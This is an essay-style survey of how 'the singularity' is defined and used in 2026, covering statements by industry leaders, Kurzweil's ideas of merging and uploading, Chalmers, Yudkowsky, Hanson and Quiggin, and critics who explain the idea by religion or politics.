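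Clark quoted Vinge's 1993 paper twice, on machines that create still more intelligent machines and on the point where people must discard their models. He then forecast outcomes including faster innovation, better health and more time with loved ones. He therefore kept Vinge's cause of the singularity but dropped most of Vinge's limit on predicting what follows it. He also omitted the paper's routes to superhuman intelligence through human brains.

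The Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe, use "the singularity" to mean a change in business trends. In February they were saying that the first quarter of 2026 might be "the first quarter of the singularity", according to TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026). In a letter to investors on 19 August, Stripe (2026) called the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and distanced itself from "millenarian forecasts". The company had seen a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start firms, and had decided to take it seriously.

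Stripe told Kahn for *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) that new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year and that incorporations through its Atlas service had more than doubled. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis in which one-person firms had increased by 20 per cent since 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. Tools that help one person do the work of several could cause these changes without being more intelligent than that person.

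The Collisons' largest ambition is a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times today's. They point out that if everyone had the income of the average Irish person, about $100,000, the world economy would reach 80 per cent of that. Vinge would have called this a glut of riches rather than a singularity unless it involved superhuman minds.

Like Ulam's sentence, the letter has already changed a little in quotation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted it as saying Stripe had decided that 1 January "marked the beginning of the singularity". Three months later, Kahn quoted the founders as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", which turned a company's working assumption into a statement about the world.

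All of these speakers gain if people believe them. Hassabis was closing a product show, Musk's company had just raised $20 billion, and Stripe counts 88 per cent of a *Forbes* list of leading AI companies as customers. *The silicon god delusion* recalls a time when a chief executive who talked like this "would bring the priest and the doctor running". Clark told his newsletter's readers that he was both narrating AI's progress and helping to cause it. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the speakers' evidence, and Clark and the Collisons gave some that others can check.

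Altman's December statement is harder to explain as advertising, because he was asking for limits on his own industry. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself unaided, would go well for people. He wanted governments to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Altman thus treats the loss of prediction, which Vinge had treated as unavoidable, as something a law might prevent.

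### Merging with machines as a defence

Altman and Musk have held on to the idea of merging people with machines. In his 2017 essay "The Merge", Altman argued that the merger had already begun, since people took instructions from their phones and social media determined how they felt. He wrote that it could continue through electrodes in the brain or just through close friendships with chatbots. He thought a merger was probably the best outcome, because two intelligent species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict.

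In 2018 Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Altman had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains well enough that they could be uploaded later. Altman told Regalado that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

Both men have funded work on brain interfaces. Musk co-founded Neuralink, partly because he hoped a fast link to computers would let people keep up with AI. Altman helped found Merge Labs, and OpenAI invested in it in January 2026. These companies are evidence that Kurzweil's idea of merging humans with machines still attracts the people who talk most about the singularity.

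The role of a human-machine merger in the argument has changed. Vinge listed brain links as one possible cause of the singularity, and Kurzweil made the merger part of the definition. Kahn describes Musk and Altman as seeing a merger as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines, so for them it is a response to the singularity. Altman wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people would probably "plug in" once good interfaces existed, while many others would live much as before. He doesn't mention uploading there.

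The dates also show that Musk and the Collisons don't mean the merger Kurzweil described in 2005. They hold that the singularity had begun by January 2026, when only a small number of patients had advanced brain implants and nobody had been able to upload a brain.

### Kurzweil's own usage in 2026

Kurzweil still expects the singularity, as he defines it, in 2045. He also still connects it to the brain, and he advises Subsense, a company that develops brain interfaces. The press now often describes his position in other people's terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, writes that he expects an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress, a view closer to Vinge's than to Kurzweil's own.

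The popular definition has also shifted. In 2011 *Time* presented the singularity as the year humans would become immortal. In December 2026 Sanders described it to *Newsweek*'s readers as a turning point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension, with no change to human bodies.

Kurzweil has loosened what he means by merging. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reports his answer to whether people can and should merge their brains with AI. He said that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine, and called this "a way of us expanding who we are". On that view, a language model extends its makers even without a physical connection to their brains, much as phones did in Altman's 2017 essay. This kind of merger needs neither nanobots nor surgery, and by Kurzweil's own account it is already under way, so he can't be waiting until 2045 for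 it.

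## Whether uploading and enhancement belong with the singularity

Kurzweil linked enhancement to the singularity partly by definition. According to the Cato Institute's 2025 review of his latest book, he uses the word as a metaphor for the merger of human and artificial intelligence, and in that sense there can be no singularity without a merger. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes a broader definition from 2005, in which the singularity transforms the whole cycle of human life, "including death itself".

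Including brain interfaces in the definition of the singularity wouldn't make them arrive any sooner. The ideas belong together only if one of them gives people a reason to believe another. Uploading or enhancement might help produce superintelligence, or superintelligence might make them possible. The arrival of superintelligence might also give people a strong reason to want them.

### Reasons to connect them

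In 2005, Kurzweil linked uploading to the singularity mainly because he expected the same research to lead to both AI and uploading. According to the review on Fourmilab, he expected engineers to copy the brain's structure, which would produce human-level AI and then runaway growth in AI. If AI had to come this way, anyone who expected it would already have accepted that most of what uploading needs would exist, including fine scanners, working models of every brain region and enough computing to run them. The remaining task would be to scan one person in more detail.

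Enhancement might also set off an intelligence explosion by itself. Yudkowsky (2007) bets that people made smarter by brain interfaces would use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. The Alignment Forum's entry on the singularity suggests that genetically altered people might start an explosion too. In both cases, people would take the place of machines in Good's feedback loop, and nothing in Good's reasoning rules this out. The process would probably be slow, though, because surgeons would have to operate on every user again for each new interface, and genetically altered children would have to grow up.

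Economic growth models supply a different connection. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, concludes that extremely rapid growth is likely once people can copy minds cheaply, whether those minds are AIs or emulated brains. A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg includes in his survey, helps to explain why. Let L be the number of people and A the level of technology:

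1. More people have more ideas, and new technology builds on old, so dA/dt = B·L·A, where B is a constant.
2. Better technology feeds more people, and the population grows until output per person is back at subsistence.
3. Together these give dL/dt = c·L², where c is another constant.

This is the hyperbolic law that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population. It stopped holding when people chose to have fewer children, because extra wealth no longer led to extra people. Copyable minds could restore that link, since an owner could make another copy whenever a copy earned more than it cost to run.

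Uploading is therefore a possible cause of a singularity. But in the model, an upload is equivalent to any other worker that can be copied. Companies can already run as many copies of an AI system as they have chips for, so if anything causes a singularity, AI is likely to do so first.

By 2024 Kurzweil also described the reverse influence, writing that people would build interfaces to the cortex "aided by superhuman AI". This is the most believable of the connections, because machines that speed up science would presumably speed up brain science. But the same reasoning applies to fusion power, cancer drugs and every other difficult research problem, so it doesn't give uploading any special tie to the singularity.

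### Chalmers on joining a world of superintelligence

Chalmers made the most careful case for discussing uploading alongside the singularity, but he left it out of his definition. For him a singularity is an intelligence explosion, and he kept to that when he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper. He comes to uploading only when he asks what place people would have in a world that contains superintelligent machines. He sees four possibilities:

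- Extinction: people die out.
- Isolation: people and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
- Inferiority: people share a world with the machines as lesser beings.
- Integration: people become superintelligent themselves.

Chalmers compares isolation to a country shutting itself off from progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority would greatly diminish the significance of human lives, and might not work because the machines would be so much faster. That leaves integration, by enhancing the brain or by emulating it and then enhancing the emulation.

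Chalmers doubts that enhancement would let people keep up with machines while any of the living brain remained. Suppose that one in every hundred steps of a merged mind's thinking still has to pass through neurons, which are no faster than before. Even if the machine part did the other ninety-nine steps instantly, the whole mind would think only 100 times faster. Kurzweil's claim that merged humans could keep up with machines therefore leads towards uploading. Chalmers concludes that people who want to match the machines will probably have to give up the biological core entirely, and that enhancement which preserves it is "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion".

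In 2010, Chalmers described three ways to upload a brain. In destructive uploading, which many people expect to work first, technicians would freeze the brain, slice it and record each layer, much as researchers have since done to map the brains of flies. In gradual uploading, tiny devices would replace the neurons one by one. The third method would scan a living brain from outside and leave it intact, but Chalmers wrote that no such technology was on the horizon.

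Like Moravec's argument about being left behind, this gives people a reason to want uploading but doesn't show that it will be ready in time. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and took "before long" to mean within centuries. Brain science might have kept pace with AI on that slow schedule, but AI is now far ahead.

Kurzweil's dates also leave a gap of more than a decade between human-level AI, which he expects by 2029, and uploading, which he expects in the early 2040s. During that time, people would live alongside machines at least as capable as themselves. Uploading would come too late to protect them in those years, and if they get through safely without it, their safety doesn't depend on it. Kurzweil could answer that links between the brain and the cloud will narrow the gap in the 2030s, but those links would need to do far more than any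 existing implant.

A person deciding whether to upload also has to consider whether the upload would be conscious. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on consciousness. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it has experiences. Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists think the right organization is enough, whatever the system is made of. Chalmers favours the functionalist view but admits that there is no accepted theory of why anything is conscious. If the biological view is right, integration by uploading would amount to extinction, because the uploads would act like the people they copied but have no experiences.

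Kurzweil has compared the mind to a picture file, which looks the same on a floppy disk as on a memory stick. Sarosiek replies that experience depends on a vulnerable body placed in a world that matters to it, so an uploaded mind would compute without experiencing anything. She mostly asserts that a body is necessary instead of proving it, and a simulated body might meet part of her objection. But Kurzweil's comparison assumes that a mind consists of information, as everyone agrees a picture does, and that is the point in dispute.

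### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky's essay is the best-known attempt to separate the ideas grouped under the term "singularity". He distinguishes three schools of thought, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date inventions |
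| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds beyond the human level will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent can predict what such minds will do |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | More intelligent minds can raise intelligence further | Each improvement sets off more than one other, and progress takes off |

Yudkowsky compares the strong claim of his school to a nuclear chain reaction, where a small difference decides the outcome. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further ones of the same size, a single improvement produces ten in total and the process dies out. If it leads to 1.1, the improvements keep multiplying until physics or resources limit them.

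He thinks the modest claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict, as his example of extending Moore's law to 2099 showed. Kurzweil's date for uploading has the same problem, because he places it more than a decade after human-level AI. An intelligence explosion in between should bring uploading well before the 2040s, and a strict prediction limit would mean that no one can date uploading. The forecast fits best with a world in which machines match people in 2029 and the earlier trends then continue unchanged.

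Kurzweil could point out that he never accepted the strong form of the event horizon. He could also treat the 2040s as the latest date for uploading, which an intelligence explosion would only bring forward. That would remove the contradiction if someone still wanted to develop uploading and was able to, but neither is certain if the explosion leaves machines in charge.

Yudkowsky also says that a school needs premises that lead to a conclusion, and he complains that most other definitions of the singularity have neither. The claim that the singularity is a merger fails this test if it is only a definition. Kurzweil did give arguments for expecting a merger, such as the yearly doubling of the machine part of the mind, but they concern implants and computing power and do not depend on his use of the word "singularity".

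### Superintelligence without uploads, and uploads without superintelligence

Current forecasts of an intelligence explosion don't depend on brain research. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (November 2026) noted that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an explosion to begin in 2027. The group had changed its estimate in response to progress in automating AI research. The date may be wrong, but if AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, the loop Good described can run without anyone scanning a brain.

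Chalmers gives a reason to think emulation would be a poor starting point anyway. He argues that human-level AI will lead to more intelligent AI if people create it by a method they can extend. Programmers can improve a program, and researchers can give a learning system more data or a better algorithm. But once an emulation reproduces a brain accurately, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Getting beyond the human level would take something else, such as a better method discovered by emulated researchers running on fast computers, or modifications that people learn to make to the emulations.

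Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes the opposite order of events, which he first explored in his 1994 essay on uploads. He assumes engineers learn to emulate brains, perhaps within a century. Companies then copy the most productive emulations, or "ems", by the billion. Most ems descend from a few hundred people, and a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. The world economy doubles every month or so, but wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em, and ordinary people live on their investments if they have any.

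Hanson's scenario has plenty of uploads but little or no superintelligence, because the uploads are about as clever as the gifted people they were copied from. It also differs from what Kurzweil promised his readers, since few of them would be among the few hundred people whom employers wanted to copy, and those who were would spend most of their time at work. The scenario looks unlikely in 2026, because AI has advanced much further than emulation, but it is logically consistent.

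Two events can be logically independent and still make each other more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of superintelligence by 2045 at 80 per cent. They think that uploading would then have a 25 per cent chance of working by the same date, but only a 1 per cent chance without superintelligence. The overall chance of uploading comes to

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.20

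On these assumptions, superintelligence makes uploading 25 times more likely, but uploading by 2045 is still unlikely. Someone who has become more confident about AI since 2022 should therefore raise their estimate for uploading too, but by much less than if the two were a single forecast.

### AI that did not come from brain scans

Kurzweil expected brain research to provide the software for AI, but today's leading models learned from data instead. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he argues that AI borrowed from the brain after all, because deep learning re-creates the powers of the neocortex. Both pass information through many layers. Early layers pick out simple features, and later ones combine them into more abstract ideas.

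Artificial neural networks do bear some resemblance to the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons in 1943. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network that recognized written characters, based on recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Networks trained on photographs also develop units that respond to edges, as cells in the visual cortex do. The science writer Adam Becker understates the resemblance in "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, when he likens it to that between a raincloud emoji and a violent storm.

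But this borrowing from neuroscience doesn't support Kurzweil's original argument. Engineers took a rough sketch of the cortex from electrode experiments done long before the scanners he was counting on. They added methods that draw little on neuroscience, including the usual way of training a network, which works backwards from each error to adjust the connections that contributed to it. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar. The rough sketch was enough for AI, but it leaves out the details of an individual's brain that uploading has to preserve.

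Uncertainty about how much computing the brain does now matters much less for AI than for uploading. Becker cites a 2008 study, co-written by Bostrom, that allowed that the brain might do ten million times as much computing as Kurzweil's upper estimate of 10^19 calculations a second. That would add 23 doublings to the computing power an upload needs, or about 31 years at the sixteen-month doubling time in Kurzweil's recent price figures. In 2005 such an error might have delayed his AI forecast too, but language models have since reached many human abilities without anyone settling the question.

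In 2024 Kurzweil said that safety concerns had slowed work on brain interfaces, but that computers might soon simulate the brain well enough for engineers to develop scanners and implants without testing them on living people. Becker objects that nobody could build such a simulation without first having the scanners. The objection is largely right, because a simulation good enough to replace human testing would need most of the facts that the scanners are meant to provide. AI can still help in more modest ways. Better tracing software, for example, would make larger brain maps cheaper.

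Becker is less reliable on AI. He called human-level AI "a long, long way off" if it needs something with the power of a human brain, and quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 2024 warning that another "AI winter" might be close. AI progress has sped up since then. His case against uploading and nanobots has held up much better, which is further evidence that forecasts about AI can succeed or fail separately from forecasts about those technologies.

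### Splitting the argument and dropping the word

In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), separated two parts of Kurzweil's newly published book. The first was the claim that faster computers would produce machines more intelligent than people. The second was a set of promised revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, whose most dramatic result was to be immortality, first through nanobots and then through uploading. Quiggin thought only the appeal to Moore's law was worth taking seriously.

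Quiggin's reason was that progress outside computing had become very slow. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day. A reader pointed out that publishing contracts were to blame for the delay, because a local edition or a legal download would have been much quicker. Believers could reply that slow cars won't matter once people can upload their brains and send them at the speed of light, but that reply dismisses Quiggin's evidence by assuming that uploading will work, which is the claim in doubt.

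Quiggin did take the other half seriously, and he asked how spending on computing changes as its price falls. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 1.2, halving the price makes people buy about 2.3 times as much, so spending rises by 15 per cent. After ten halvings spending would have quadrupled, and computing would take up more and more of the economy. At 0.8, spending would fall to a quarter over the same ten halvings, and computing would become a nearly free convenience. Steady growth requires a value very close to 1, which economists call a knife-edge.

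Quiggin republished the review twice in autumn 2026. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he added a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. That comparison is hard to reconcile with what AI systems achieved in mathematics that year. He was more careful in November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). He wrote that superintelligent agents would take over the economy if they became a reality, but he found it a bit more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone. Uploading plays no part in either outcome, so economists can debate both without mentioning it.

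Other writers debated the word itself. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), Brad Templeton, who had published an electronic edition of one of Vinge's novels, argued that the term was wrong for people who knew the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. He gave the origin of language as an example of an earlier singularity, since nobody could have explained poetry to a creature that could not speak. Yet he thought there was no particular moment when speech began. Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, defended the word in a comment. He wrote that if a machine improved itself fast enough, people might look back on a period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when everything changed.

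Sandberg found that writers, including Vinge, often combine several meanings of the term and treat events that will probably happen together as if they must. Of the nine meanings he lists, the closest to Kurzweil's merger is a "phase transition", a shift to a new form of organization. This could include posthumans succeeding humanity, for example, but it would also cover a world in which AIs replaced people altogether.

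Nick Bostrom took part in the 1998 debate on Vinge's concept, but he gave up the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). He explains that people had used it in many different senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations had nothing to do with his argument, so he wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead. The Singularity Institute had changed its name in 2013.

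Bostrom still considers some of the ideas that people had attached to the word "singularity". He reports Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Growth therefore sped up about 246 times and then about 144 times. Another speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Bostrom puts little weight on the pattern, but finds it hard to imagine such growth without minds much faster than biological ones. Later in the book he considers brain emulation and biological enhancement as possible routes to superintelligence. He can discuss them without the word because he judges each route on its own evidence.

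### Critics who explain the link by motive

Other critics ask why anyone wanted to join these ideas, and many compare the result to religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, in which believers feel out of place in the present world, expect a new one, and hope to enter it in purified bodies. The philosopher John Gray's *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) is mostly about Victorian researchers who looked for evidence of life after death and Bolsheviks who hoped that science would abolish death. Gray sees Kurzweil's singularity as a later attempt to get from science what religion used to offer.

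In 2013 the Kenyon Review portrayed Kurzweil as the prophet of a new god and wrote that death had to disappear from his future, as it does from "any thoroughly religious vision". Sarosiek calls Kurzweil's 2024 book a "secular eschatology", meaning an account of humanity's final destiny without God. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) writes that he used to find the believers funny, but now they scare him. The political scientist Henry Farrell prefers an older comparison, to alchemy (*What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, 2026).

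Vinge noticed the resemblance early. In the afterword to *Marooned in Realtime*, which Becker quotes, he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 should coincide with what he considered objective evidence of a coming singularity. Yudkowsky, more irritated, complained of a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", which he said people invent when they have read about the singularity at third hand and missed all three arguments. Their replies defend the intelligence explosion better than they defend forecasts of uploading by a given date, for which the hope far exceeds the evidence.

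The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a political explanation in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, among them transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and ideas, and that their hopes of improving humanity descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that the movements' shared ideology drives the race to build human-level AI, and that developers should instead make systems for specific, well-defined purposes.

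The history of the word supports part of this. Members of the same Extropian mailing list, including Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, discussed life extension, uploading and Vinge's singularity in the 1990s. Good's fallback plan of "specially bred men and women" is an uncomfortable example of the link to eugenics. But the acronym groups together people who disagree about almost everything that matters for policy. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence, Kurzweil expects it to make people immortal, and many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. A shared origin can explain why these ideas became popular together, but it doesn't show that people who hold one of them now hold the rest, or that any of them is false.

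Becker's explanation is more personal and starts with the death of Kurzweil's father, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has since fed his father's writings into a language model so that he can ask it questions. Becker also sees a wish for control, since programmers could govern a universe made of computers and prevent anything bad from happening again. Kurzweil has spoken openly about his grief, so that part of the explanation is hardly speculation, but the wish for control is Becker's interpretation.

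None of these motives can show that uploading won't work. Alchemists tried to turn cheap metals into gold, mostly out of greed, but they failed because chemical reactions don't change the nucleus of an atom. In 1980 physicists in California did make a few thousand atoms of gold from bismuth, using a particle accelerator at great expense. Horgan made a better argument against Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he pointed out that medicine had made little progress against schizophrenia and that nobody knew how brains produce minds.

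A forecaster's motives do matter when readers have to take his judgement on trust. If people's hopes of being uploaded influence their forecasts, the dates they predict should tend to fall within their own lifetimes, and this can be checked. Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology once compared the dates by which various people expected to be able to upload themselves with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to Kevin Kelly, the dates matched. Her sample was small and informal. Armstrong and Sotala looked for a similar pattern in their collection of predictions about human-level AI and did not find it. Wishful thinking may therefore have influenced the dates for uploading more than the dates for AI. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, will be 84 in 2032, when he expects longevity escape velocity.
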